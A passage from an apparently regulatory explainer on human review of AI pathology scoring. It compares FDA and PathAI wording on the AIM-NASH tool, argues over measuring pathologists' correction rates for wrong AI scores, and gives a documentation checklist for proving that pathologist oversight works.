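| Main evidence | Non-inferior to individual pathologists on steatosis and fibrosis, superior on inflammation and ballooning | Similar to individual pathologists in agreement with expert consensus |
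| Two-point rule | In the description of the workflow | Not mentioned |

FDA describes the pathologist's responsibility more strongly and the software's advantage more cautiously. This wording is also why the two-point rule needs to be prominent, since it is hard to call a pathologist fully responsible for a score if the procedure doesn't let them change it by one point.

PathAI (2025) describes the tool as "as accurate as a consensus of pathologists", a stronger claim than FDA makes. FDA's comparison was with individual pathologists, and assisted reads did slightly worse than a second panel on two of the four scores. PathAI also states that the tool is "not for use in diagnostic procedures". The company says drug developers can rely on the qualification in their FDA applications without a new review of the tool, if they stay within its context of use.

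### No clear requirement to measure the correction rate

None of these rules clearly requires a manufacturer to measure how often pathologists correct wrong AI scores. FDA's special controls require accuracy data with and without the software, averaged over slides the software scored correctly and those it scored incorrectly. Article 14 requires that reviewers be able to remain aware of automation bias, and PathAI's monitoring plan includes a count of disagreements. FDA or a notified body could still ask for a correction rate when reviewing a particular product.

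There are two reasons not to make it a universal requirement. First, the rate depends on the kinds of error in the test, so a product that makes crude mistakes could score better than one that makes only subtle ones. Second, the accuracy of the final score affects patients regardless of whether the software or the pathologist is responsible for it.

Measuring the effect of pathologist review matters more when the manufacturer names the review as a protection against software errors, because ISO 14971, the main international standard for managing device risks, expects companies to verify that each protection works. The European Medicines Agency relied partly on pathologist review when it accepted AIM-NASH's failed ballooning overlay, yet adding a pathologist barely improved agreement with the reference standard on usable slides.

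A manufacturer often already has the data for a first estimate, because the required reader study includes assisted reads of slides the software scored wrongly. Those slides may be few, so a separate test with planted errors would cover more kinds of mistake.

### A documentation checklist

The checklist is for a companion diagnostic or scoring aid in which the pathologist makes the final decision.

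| Claim | Where to state it | Evidence | What isn't enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pathologist reviews every score | Intended use, instructions | Software that blocks release without sign-off, and logs that confirm it | A sentence in the instructions |
| The pathologist knows when not to trust the score | Instructions, training | Usability test with failed stains, poor scans and wrong tumor regions | A certificate of attendance |
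| The pathologist can override the score | Intended use, instructions | Usability test of the override, with any limits stated | A reject button that needs a supervisor's approval |
| Review with the software is accurate | Performance summary | Assisted-reader study with results for each cut-off | Higher agreement between pathologists |
| The pathologist catches software errors | Risk management file | Correction rate by type of error, with the rate of wrongly rejected scores | A low override rate |
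| Review still works after launch | Monitoring plan | Override data, audits of accepted scores and comparison with a reference standard | A count of complaints |
| Updates don't weaken the review | Change plan | Comparison with the first authorized version, and new user tests if the screen changes | Comparison with the previous version only |

A claim is easier to prove if it describes specific actions. "The pathologist reviews every score" could describe a five-second glance. A better version is "Before release, the pathologist examines the control tissue and the whole tumor, checks two areas at high magnification, and accepts or rejects the score." The software can require an entry for each step.

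If a check of 1,000 released results finds no missing entries, the true rate of missing entries is probably below 0.3%. The entries don't prove that the pathologist looked carefully, so the file still needs the reader study and the correction rate.
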